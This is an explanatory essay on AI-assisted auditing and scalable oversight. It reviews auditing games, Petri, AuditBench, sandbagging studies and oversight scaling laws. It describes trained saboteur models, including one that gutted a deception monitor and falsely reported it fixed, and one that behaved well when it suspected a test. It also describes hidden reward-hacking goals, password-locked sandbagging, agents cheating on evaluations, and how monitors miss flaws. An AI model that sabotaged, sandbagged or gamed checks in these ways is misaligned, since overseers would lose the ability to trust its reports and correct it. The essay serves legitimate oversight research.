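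Some researchers require the formal check from the start. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 problems that were open as of August 2026 and count one as solved only if an AI system proves or disproves the conjecture in Lean. This means nobody has to grade a long argument in ordinary language, but a correct proof doesn't count if the system can't formalise it. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

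Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the claim in the manuscript, just as someone has to check that a software test matches the problem description. Lean also can't determine whether a result is new or important. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found only seven relevant, one of which had been formally verified. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. In both Go and mathematics, a mechanical check can confirm a result that people can't yet explain or use.

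### Waiting and judgement

Waiting works when later events show who was right, but a single outcome is often weak evidence. If a system gives a 90% chance to events that happen 80% of the time, its users would need roughly 100 independent forecasts to be fairly confident that it was wrong. At one forecast a month, that would take more than eight years. A game of Go lasts hours at most, and KataGo lost so often that luck could not explain the results. Waiting is also a poor way to confirm a flaw when the evidence would be the harm that an overseer wants to prevent.

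When none of the other methods applies, people have to rely on judgement, as mathematicians did long before Lean. In early 2026, OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge that tests AI on research-level mathematics. After expert feedback, the company thought at least five were likely correct, but an attempt it had been confident in turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Several others were still under review.

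Reviewers with too much to read also start to judge by appearances. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Deleting them would be a sensible way to save time, but it would also discard correct results that are badly written, and where judgement is the only check, nobody may ever discover the mistake.

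### Why accurate reviewers can still be mostly wrong

Suppose an automated search reports 1,000 flaws in a system, of which 50 are real. A reviewer who judges both real and false reports correctly 90% of the time would confirm 45 of the real ones and 95 of the 950 false ones. Only 32% of the 140 confirmed reports would be real.

More generally, let *r* be the share of reports that are real, *s* the share of real flaws that a check passes, and *f* the share of false ones that it passes. The share of confirmed flaws that are real is

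r·s / (r·s + (1 − r)·f)

A mechanical check that passes all 50 real flaws and 0.1% of the false ones lets through about one false flaw, so about 98% of what it confirms is correct. Most of its advantage over a reviewer comes from accepting far fewer false flaws. A reviewer who recognised every real flaw but still accepted 10% of the false ones would produce a list that was only 34% correct.

Asking a second reviewer to confirm the first one's findings would help if their mistakes were independent. The two would confirm about 40 real flaws and ten false ones, so around 81% of the list would be correct, but they would miss about ten real flaws. In practice, the same misleading report is likely to fool both reviewers, so the gain would be smaller.

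A mechanical check can also look better than it is. Suppose it has faults like those in SWE-bench Verified and rejects 20 of the 50 real flaws. About 97% of the flaws it confirmed would still be real, but an overseer who looked only at those would not know that 20 real flaws were missing.

The effect is worse if developers also use the reviewer's verdict to reward the search. In the example, 95 of the 140 rewards would go to false reports that misled the reviewer, about twice as many as would go to real flaws. Further training could then make the false reports more persuasive. The Go adversary could not raise its win rate this way, because the final score decided each game.

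## Has AI-assisted auditing worked on language models?

AI-assisted audits have caught language models that misbehaved openly, and some that researchers had trained to keep a secret. The audits did much worse when models hid how capable they were. Most of the evidence comes from flaws that researchers planted, because otherwise nobody knows for certain what an audit should have found.

A language model may flatter its users, invent citations or favour one country in policy discussions. No rule for detecting these flaws is as simple as counting points on a Go board. AI companies look for them in alignment audits, which investigate a model for hidden or unintended behaviour.

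### Planting a flaw to know the answer

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes two difficulties with alignment audits. They take a lot of researchers' time, and afterwards nobody can be sure that they caught everything. An auditing game avoids the second difficulty. One team trains a model to have a particular flaw. Another team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, investigates the model and reports what it thinks is wrong, and the organisers compare the report with the actual flaw. They don't have to be better auditors than the investigating team to do this, just as someone can tell who won a game from the final score without being a better player.

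*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes an auditing game that several later games build on. The researchers trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means seeking high scores in ways its developers did not intend, and to conceal that goal. Three of four human teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. Repeating the game would narrow that range, but each repeat needs new players who don't know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce.

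Anthropic therefore built AI agents to replace the auditors, since an agent can start the same game from scratch any number of times. Its investigator agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine the activity inside a network. The agent won the Marks game 13% of the time. It tended to fix on an early idea, so Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

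Even when an investigator finds the right answer, someone has to recognise it. If the investigators' successes were independent, a group of ten would produce at least one correct answer 75% of the time, but it could be mixed in with as many as nine wrong ones. This problem didn't arise with KataGo, because the score showed which attacks had worked. Anthropic also developed the investigator on the same auditing game it used for the test, so the agent may do worse on others.

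A second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers named in advance. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. A third agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel, without being told what to look for, and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. In the process it produced many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to review.

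Anthropic developed the third agent for its pre-release audit of the Claude 4 models. The agent found several behaviours that the company described in the system card, the safety document published with a model. One was the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, a tendency of some conversations to drift into spiritual language. Nobody had planted these behaviours, so their discovery is evidence that an automated search can find natural flaws. But there was no list of natural flaws to check against, so the number the agent missed is unknown.

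### How an automated auditor works

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, takes a similar approach. It uses three AI models, which *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) calls the auditor, the target and the judge. An audit goes roughly as follows:

1. A person writes a seed instruction that tells the auditor what kind of behaviour to look for. Version 2.0 came with 181 of these, according to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026).
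2. The auditor invents a scenario and plays every part in it except the target's. It writes the user's messages, and if the target tries to open a file or run a program, the auditor makes up the result.
3. The conversation continues over many turns. If an approach leads nowhere, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try another.
4. The judge reads the transcript and scores it on a list of qualities. Petri 2.0 has 38 by default, one of which is simply how concerning the behaviour is.
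5. People read the transcripts that the judge scored as most worrying.

The first three steps resemble the Go adversary's search, but the adversary had to learn by playing KataGo, while the auditor is an existing language model that relies on what it already knows. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) cites a finding by Petri's developers that the auditor model's ability limits how well the tool works.

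The judge's score also means less than a result in Go. Petri's developers found that absolute scores depend on the mix of seed instructions, while comparisons between models remain informative. An auditor can therefore say that one model behaves worse than another on the same seeds, but can't conclude from the scores alone that a model is safe enough to release.

Another difference is that an audit finding may depend on a situation that would never arise in real use. Petri can place its target in any situation it can describe, much as Wang and colleagues could place KataGo in a hand-built position that no opponent would ever reach. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in a joint exercise, Anthropic looked for the most concerning actions a model might take if it had the opportunity, without trying to estimate how likely that opportunity was. This is a sensible way to find dangerous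 tendencies, but someone still has to decide whether the situation is realistic.

### Catching models that sabotage openly

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's audits would detect a model that was working against the company. The team trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, but did not train them to hide it from an audit. Two other versions had no such training. The researchers then ran Anthropic's internal version of Petri with the settings of a real pre-release audit, which produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

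Bowman classified all five correctly, which random guessing would achieve about 3% of the time. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the others. In one transcript, a model had to repair a crashing program that monitored other AI systems for signs of deception. The model changed the program so that it no longer looked for anything, then reported that the program was fixed.

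Without Bowman, Petri would have singled out only one of the three saboteurs. It had found clear evidence against the other two, and its scores and summaries of individual transcripts were almost always right. But that evidence was lost when it averaged the scores and summarised thousands of conversations, because even the harmless models behaved erratically in many of them. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those that scored highest for bizarre behaviour.

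This is close to the division of labour in Go, where a machine searches and a person confirms, but here the person had more to do. A computer could count KataGo's losses, whereas Bowman had to recognise that a few conversations mattered far more than the average. He also depended on the scores to choose what to read, because reading all 2,100 transcripts at five minutes each would have taken 175 hours. He could therefore easily have missed a flaw that the AI judge did not detect.

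The game was easier than a real audit of a deceptive model would be, because the saboteurs did not try to hide and also misbehaved in some programming tasks unrelated to Anthropic. But both harmless models were more erratic than the Claude models Anthropic releases, which made the game harder. Treutlein and colleagues say that average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if the harmless models had been as well behaved as released ones.

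Anthropic had already audited Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 before release, and it cites those audits as evidence that its models are unlikely to sabotage it. The game supports relying on such audits to catch a model that sabotages openly, but not one that takes care to avoid being caught.

### A benchmark of 56 models with planted behaviours

AuditBench tests auditing agents on many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and writing programs with the test answers built in. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which produced 56 models.

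The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could talk to the target and, depending on the run, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI model that knew the answer checked whether any were right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many different openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format, which sometimes produced output the target would not give as an assistant. Tools that examined the target's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall. One of them, meant to make the target more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3% because targets falsely reported faults and the agent investigated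 those instead.

Results also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the target. The agent's average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which type a naturally flawed model would resemble, so Sheshadri and colleagues warn that testing a tool on only one type could give false confidence.

In the most instructive failures, the agent had evidence of the target's flaw but missed it. One target's flaw was memorising test answers. A tool showed that its activity was related to the format of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never checked for memorisation. Another target became increasingly excitable as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this plainly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

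Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis against the evidence but hard to think of the right one. The same was true of the ring attack in Go. The benchmark's scoring understates the difficulty, though, because an agent received full credit even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong, and the model that picked out the correct guess knew the answer. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate all ten guesses.

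### Models that hide what they can do

Auditors did worst in games about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Sandbagging matters because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two sandbagging and three honest. The sandbagging models performed badly unless their input contained a hidden password, so the organisers could use the password to prove what the models could really do.

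The team that trained the models went to some trouble to mislead the auditors:

- Cedar, a sandbagging model, imitated a much smaller one. When asked how many musical instruments were in a list, it answered 8 instead of 11, a believable mistake for a small model.
- Oak, the other sandbagging model, underperformed only on hacking exercises. Its "password" was the number of spaces used to indent the descriptions of its tools.
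- Yew was an honest small model, padded with layers that did nothing so that it looked like a larger one.
- Baobab and Maple were honest but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives or switching languages while reasoning.

Three or four auditors had 160 person-hours and full access to the models' weights, but at first could not train the models. They read transcripts, used AI tools to summarise and compare them, tried various prompts and looked for signs of deception in the networks' activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, whereas calling every model honest would have got three right. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

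In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer from a test restored its full ability, and they identified it as sandbagging. They became less suspicious of Maple, but also of Oak, which they had correctly flagged before. They finished with two correct classifications. They ran out of time to try this kind of training on Yew or on Oak's hacking exercises. Taylor and colleagues think it would probably have cleared Yew and exposed Oak.

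Even then, the evidence would not have been as clear as a lost game of Go. Training on one example restored the sandbagging models' abilities every time, but it sometimes also improved honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The researchers advise developers to use such training as a precaution, since it can remove undetected sandbagging.

The game shows that a language model may fail a test because it can't do the task or because it chose not to, and the two can look identical. This problem never arose with KataGo, which always tried to win, so a loss from a winning position was evidence of a flaw.

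This was a single game with one team of auditors, so it gives no reliable estimate of how often auditors would fail. The sandbagging models may also have been unusually hard to catch, because their makers trained the behaviour in directly. A model that reasoned in writing about whether to underperform might reveal its sandbagging there, but it might also resist the retraining that worked on Cedar.

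### People and programs as auditors

The table compares the games. "Chat" means that the auditor could talk to the model but not see inside it.

| Game | Who searched | Access | How success was judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal | Four human teams | Various auditing tools | Found the goal | 3 of 4 |
| Hidden goal | One AI agent | Chat, training data, internal activity | Found the goal | 13% |
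| Hidden goal | Many AI agents, combined | The same | Found the goal | 42% |
| Ten planted behaviours | One AI agent | Chat | Uncovered the behaviour | 7 of 10 |
| Open sabotage | Petri alone | Chat | Singled out the saboteur | 1 of 3 |
| Open sabotage | Petri and one person | Chat | Classified each model | 5 of 5 |
| AuditBench | One AI agent | Chat | One of ten guesses correct | 35.5% |
| AuditBench | One AI agent with the best tool | Chat and text completion | One of ten guesses correct | 58.0% |
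| Sandbagging | 3–4 people with AI tools | Weights, no training | Classified each model | 1 of 5 |
| Sandbagging | The same people | Weights and training | Classified each model | 2 of 5 |

People have been better at finding flaws in language models than they were at finding them in Go programs. The hidden-goal game is the closest to a direct contest between people and AI auditors, and human teams won it more often than Anthropic's agents. The contest was uneven, because teams of experts competed against agents built in 2025, and some agents failed in ways a person would not, such as losing track of a long investigation. Newer agents may well do better.

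People will probably still be more useful on language models. A player who experimented with KataGo saw no sign of progress until the ring was nearly captured, whereas a person who chats with a model can recognise odd behaviour from a single reply. *AuditBench* partly supports this, since flattery and self-promotion appeared in ordinary answers and the agent found them reliably without any special tool. Behaviours that depend on an unusual trigger are harder to notice, as progress towards capturing the ring was. For example, a person could chat with Oak for weeks without noticing how its tool descriptions were indented.

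In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) tested how people and AI systems audit together. They asked 71 students, most of them new to this kind of testing, to make an AI shopping assistant behave badly. Each student had 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with three AI agents. One agent suggested what to try, another flagged possible failures in the assistant's answers, and the third drafted a report. The average success rate rose from 4.0% without the agents to 14.2% with them, although half the students had no success either way.

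Part of that increase may come from how the students judged their results. No independent expert checked whether an attempt had succeeded, and students may have been more willing to count an attempt as a success once an AI agent had flagged a problem. Attempts that students wrote themselves succeeded 4.4% of the time without AI help but 12.9% of the time in the assisted session. The students may have learned from the AI's suggestions, as some of them said, or they may have counted more of the model's answers as failures.

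The students did little to correct the AI agents. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. The detecting agent flagged a failure in 275 of 310 answers, and the students gave the failure the same label as the agent in 96% of these. Yet they counted only 51 attempts as successful in the whole session, so they apparently accepted the agent's label for many attempts that they did not think had worked. This suggests that they were still judging for themselves, but it also makes the labels in their reports poor evidence of what they thought.

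A better test would plant errors and count how many the reviewers found. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which machine-learning researchers look for errors in a research paper written by an AI agent. One group can question AI auditors about the paper and the work behind it, while another has the paper and the code but may not use AI tools. Because the organisers planted the errors themselves, they can check how well the reviewers did without relying on the reviewers' own opinion.

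Suggestions from a machine can also narrow a search. Six students in Park and colleagues' study said that the AI's suggestions had influenced what they tried next, and one began to write in the same style. The *AuditBench* agent behaved similarly when it received summaries of Petri's conversations with the target. It asked the target about a third as many questions as it did without them, often pursued ideas from the summaries, and succeeded in 30.9% of runs, down from 35.5%. It was much more likely to find a tendency to agree with users who were wrong, but it missed other behaviours that it would normally have found. Human and AI auditors may do better to explore alone before reading what others have found.

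### Planted flaws and natural ones

KataGo's ring weakness was a natural flaw, but almost all the games in the table use planted ones, which may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the extra training that plants a flaw changes a small part of the network in ways researchers can often identify, whereas a flaw that developed during ordinary training may be more spread out. But planted flaws can also be harder to find, because nobody designs natural flaws to defeat an audit, and most models with natural flaws aren't trained to deny them.

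*How to train your model organism* (2026) tested whether an auditing agent could identify biases about race, gender or age that researchers had planted in medical AI models. The agent found racial bias most often and age bias least. Its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. This suggests that auditing agents may have more trouble finding flaws that a model never mentions.

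*Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested AI auditors on misbehaviour that arose naturally. AI agents were trying to improve machine-learning programs for scientific problems, and in five early runs they cheated on the evaluation. The researchers gave the records of these runs to AI auditors from three companies. All three flagged the cheating every time, and people who checked the 15 reports found them accurate. The auditors also agreed that 40 other runs were clean.

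These auditors knew what to look for because their instructions listed four kinds of cheating, which the researchers had drawn from the same early runs. They also had to quote the relevant action and code for each finding, which made the findings easy for a person to check. The result shows that AI auditors can recognise known kinds of misconduct in a long record, and that people can confirm what the auditors find. It is only weak evidence of whether the auditors would notice a new kind.

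### When a model recognises a test

A language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, because an invented scenario may contain details that don't fit real use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, an audit will make it look safer than it is. Tests of KataGo did not have this problem, because it could not distinguish a researcher's adversary from an ordinary opponent.

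In the study by Treutlein and colleagues, an employee in an invented scenario demanded that one of the saboteurs release another AI model without permission. In its private reasoning, the saboteur mentioned its hidden goal of harming Anthropic, but it considered that the request might be a test and that refusing could earn it more trust for later sabotage. It refused, just as an auditor would want, and only its written reasoning exposed it as a saboteur. The researchers say they have not yet tried saboteurs that notice tests and behave well during them.

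Researchers have tried to make the scenarios more convincing, for example by giving the auditor real program code. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes audits that begin with part of a real session between a person and an AI agent, which the auditor then continues. In comparisons with 30 other real transcripts, these audits seemed more realistic 42% of the time, almost the same as the 43% for the original sessions. Ordinary Petri audits scored much lower.

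Across 900 of the continued audits, no model said outright that it was being tested, and a check for such remarks flagged only uncertain cases. This is an improvement in how the audits look, but some models could have recognised the test without saying so, since the check covered only what they wrote. The method also needs records of real use, which a developer has in large numbers but an outside auditor may not.

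More realistic material can change an audit's results. *Audit tools of the trade* examines whether giving the auditor extra resources changes how often the target misbehaves, and reports that results can be sensitive to those resources. A developer who compares this year's model with last year's therefore has to keep the auditor's materials the same, or any difference in results may come from the audit rather than the models.

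### Whether the people in charge still understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues found that no leading laboratory is known to use scalable oversight protocols in production. This is compatible with Anthropic's use of automated auditors before release if "protocols" refers to methods such as debate, which are meant for work that people could not judge alone. Petri mostly helps with volume, since Bowman could understand any of the transcripts he read but could not have produced or read thousands of them.

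AI systems also add to the volume of work that needs oversight. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. They think automation could widen or narrow the gap. AI agents leave detailed records and can help to review them, but they also produce more work, and people who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that people and AI agents could miss the same errors and become wrongly confident.

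Some evidence suggests that people building AI already check code less closely. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human review comments per line had fallen.

Their remedy is the comprehension audit, which tests people instead of models. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and the people responsible for it must answer questions about it without help from AI, as in an oral thesis defence. No single person has to know everything, but someone in the group must understand each important part. If the group fails, work that depends on the research would stop until they have filled the gaps in their understanding. Repeated failures would suspend the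 team's permission to release anything and could force it to withdraw earlier releases.

Pelrine passed something like this test when he beat KataGo without a computer. Comprehension audits would be less demanding in one important respect: researchers would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably. They would still have to know in depth how their code was designed and what it does. A team could therefore pass the audit and still be unable to say whether its model had a hidden flaw.

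## When can people trust an AI that searches for another AI's flaws?

People didn't need to trust the adversary that beat KataGo, because they could tell from the final score whether each attack had worked. An AI that audits a language model usually produces a written report instead, which may describe a flaw that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

The final score let the researchers confirm any flaw the adversary exploited, but not rule out flaws it missed. An adversary that had stopped trying to win would have made KataGo look safe. The researchers had little reason to worry about this, because they rewarded the adversary only for winning. People who use a general-purpose AI model as an auditor can't be so sure what its training encouraged. They need little trust in the auditor to act on a flaw they can reproduce, but a report of no flaws is reliable only if the auditor searched well.

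### When a model learns to exploit its overseer

Gleave and his colleagues warned that a "helper" AI with blind spots could reward the behaviour it was supposed to prevent. In the online discussion of the Go result, Gleave debated this with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

Their main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots. People compare a model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the main model to earn high scores from the reward model. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, the main model learns to give it.

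Greenblatt doubted that this was a serious problem. He argued that people see the bad answers and mark them down, the reward model learns from the new ratings, and the trick stops working. The main model may find another trick, but people can correct that too. Developers therefore need human feedback more often, but they already have commercial reasons to reduce that need. Greenblatt thought much the same would apply to debate and similar oversight methods. He agreed that AI systems' weakness against deliberate attack mattered in general, but not that it would spoil this kind of training.

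Gleave largely accepted the argument for ordinary training with human feedback. At worst, he wrote, the model would keep moving from one trick to the next, which would be "useless, but probably not that dangerous". He still thought the extra feedback could be very expensive, especially for tasks that suit the method less well than those where it already works. Companies would want to automate those tasks anyway, and might settle for less reliable measures of success.

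His main objection was that people can correct the reward model only if they can tell that an answer is bad. They can't do this when an AI's work is too complex for them to judge, which is when they need help with oversight.

Gleave also gave what he considered the best argument for Greenblatt's side. Oversight methods for difficult tasks already have to cope with people who often answer "I don't know". Developers could train the helper to give the same answer when it notices something suspicious, and leave those cases to the oversight method. The helper would then have to recognise a trick, but not understand how it works. Gleave thought this was plausibly easier than making the helper fully robust, but still hard.

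This is hard because an AI can be confident when it is wrong. To avoid the ring attack in this way, KataGo would have had to report that it was unsure, but it stayed confident of winning until it was too late to save the game. Greenblatt's argument is convincing where people can recognise a bad answer once they see it. Elsewhere, it depends on AI helpers reporting that they are unsure when their answers are likely to be wrong.

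### When the auditor and its target share blind spots

A second AI auditor is useful only if it catches flaws that the first one misses. Suppose each of two auditors misses 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same flaws, the second auditor adds nothing and the pair still misses 20%. In general, the share of flaws that both miss is

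m² + ρ · m · (1 − m)

where *m* is the miss rate of each auditor and ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives 12%, three times the figure for independent auditors.

Shared blind spots also make estimates of the remaining flaws too low when those estimates rely on the overlap between two auditors' findings. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each auditor finds 80. If their misses are independent, about 64 flaws will appear on both lists, and 80 × 80 / 64 gives the correct total of 100. If both find the same 80, the calculation gives a total of 80, and the overseer concludes that no flaws remain when there are still 20.

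KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo shared a blind spot for rings, although different teams had built them. All three programs had learned by playing against themselves, so their errors were not independent. A player who used Leela Zero to check KataGo's evaluation of a ring would probably have got the same wrong answer from both.

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they also have a lot in common. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a measure of model similarity called CAPA and finds that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as they become more capable. In a preliminary analysis of the causes, instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, made the trend worse. If the trend continues, a newer auditor may find more flaws than an older one, but a second new model will be less useful as a check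 on the first.

### When the person in charge believes the wrong answer

People can also reach the wrong conclusion because of what an AI tells them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in two studies where people answered difficult questions with an AI model's help. The questions covered law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. The model was right 75% of the time, and participants knew only that it was right most of the time but not always.

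In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, talked to an older OpenAI model about them, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have done slightly better by always accepting the model's answer. Talking to the model raised their confidence in its answer more when it was right than when it was wrong, multiplying the odds they gave that answer by about 4.5 and 2.2 respectively, on average.

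Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40, the participant had drawn out a contradiction, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. Looking for contradictions would not work against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deception.

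The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read the AI's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without any other AI. Half of them also received a list of questions that the same model had written to help them check its answer. The freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, and neither group did better than the model alone.

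After doing research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, including in the part of the study that paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, even if that support did not settle the question. Ten other people who did the research without seeing an AI's answer averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answer did harm, but the result suggests that some people would do better to research a question before seeing the AI's answer.

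These results also weaken some of the earlier evidence that people can get good answers from a model they don't trust. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' data and found that, on general knowledge questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. The participants may have succeeded simply by relying on their own knowledge when they had it and accepting the model's answer when they didn't. This strategy becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know.

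*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models that, unlike the AI in these studies, were trying to persuade people. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had helped choose the study's topics and had prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something neutral, and the AI models moved them by 12.9.

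The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. People could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and the feeling that the other side had "lied or made things up" was 0.05.

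Hackenburg and colleagues mention human auditors among the people a misaligned AI might try to persuade, but they did not test any. Their participants were members of the public discussing politics, and a professional auditor with access to logs and code might be harder to mislead. The AI's influence also faded. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But this would help little if an auditor approved a model on the day of the conversation.

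### When the target is far more capable than the overseer

A large difference in ability could make each of these problems worse. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chances of successful oversight depend on it. They had language models play four games in which one side, the overseer, tries to catch or stop the other, the target. From the results they gave every model two Elo ratings for each game, one for each role. Elo ratings convert a difference in points into a chance of winning:

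P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((T − O) / 400))

where *O* is the overseer's rating and *T* the target's. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They used this comparison to estimate how well an overseer would do against a target 400 points ahead of it in general ability.

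| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success | Who gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer among six players | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% | Target |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in an invented scenario | 9.4% | Overseer |

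A debate judge who guessed would be right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games, so the much better figure for debate is not directly comparable to the others. Recchia and colleagues add that the debate questions did not get harder as the models got better, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers.

The estimates already assume that overseers get help. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of each step's chance. Engels and colleagues calculated the success rate for different numbers of steps and reported the highest.

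Adding intermediate models between the overseer and the target helps only if the game favours the overseer when both sides are equally able. Suppose this advantage is worth 400 points, the target is 400 points ahead in general ability, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game for both sides. In a single step, the two differences cancel out and the overseer has a 50% chance of success. With one intermediate model halfway between them in ability, the overseer at each step has a 200-point advantage and a 76% chance of success, so the chance that both steps succeed is about 58%. If the game gives the overseer no advantage at equal ability, using two steps instead of one lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

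Small risks also add up if a company has to repeat the process for every new model. If each round has an independent 99% chance of success, at least one failure is more likely than not within 69 rounds.

The percentages in the table are rough guides at best. They come from lines fitted to the results of models that are now old and were only following instructions to deceive or oversee. Many of the faults in Backdoor Code would have been obvious to a person. In Wargames, another AI model narrated the story and decided whether the target had escaped.

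The Go adversary also shows that an overseer can be much weaker than its target and still succeed, if developers can train it on a task with a reliable score. The adversary played Go poorly, but it beat KataGo because it had trained for that one opponent. The overseers in these four games had no such training. A capable AI can also fail at oversight. Recchia and colleagues cite research in which language models often failed to show that a program was subtly wrong even when they could write a correct one themselves.

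### Checkable evidence and planted flaws

The simplest safeguard is to ask an auditor for a working demonstration of each flaw, as software maintainers do. The evidence must be conclusive, though, because partial confirmation may be what misled the participants in the second study by Recchia and colleagues.

The experiments give some support to two other measures. A second AI could argue against the auditor's conclusion, since people who read arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong. Overseers could also limit the length of the auditor's messages, since this removed the AI's advantage over skilled debaters, though it was still as persuasive as some of the best in the world.

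A report of no flaws is harder to support. Overseers can test the auditor on planted flaws, as in the auditing games, but they need many tests to show that it rarely misses one. At 95% confidence, an auditor that finds 20 out of 20 planted flaws could still miss up to about 14% of flaws like them. To show at the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, it would have to find 299 out of 299. The same tests can show whether two auditors tend to miss the same flaws. If an auditor might have a reason to protect its target, for example because the two are versions of the same model, overseers should plant some of the flaws in that target.

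*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses cases with known answers to decide how much human review an AI system needs. In the paper's example, AI agents examine patients' records to answer questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury soon after a scan. Each agent gives a verdict, cites the evidence and states its confidence, and a rule determines which verdicts a clinician must review. The researchers choose the rule using one set of cases and test it on another.

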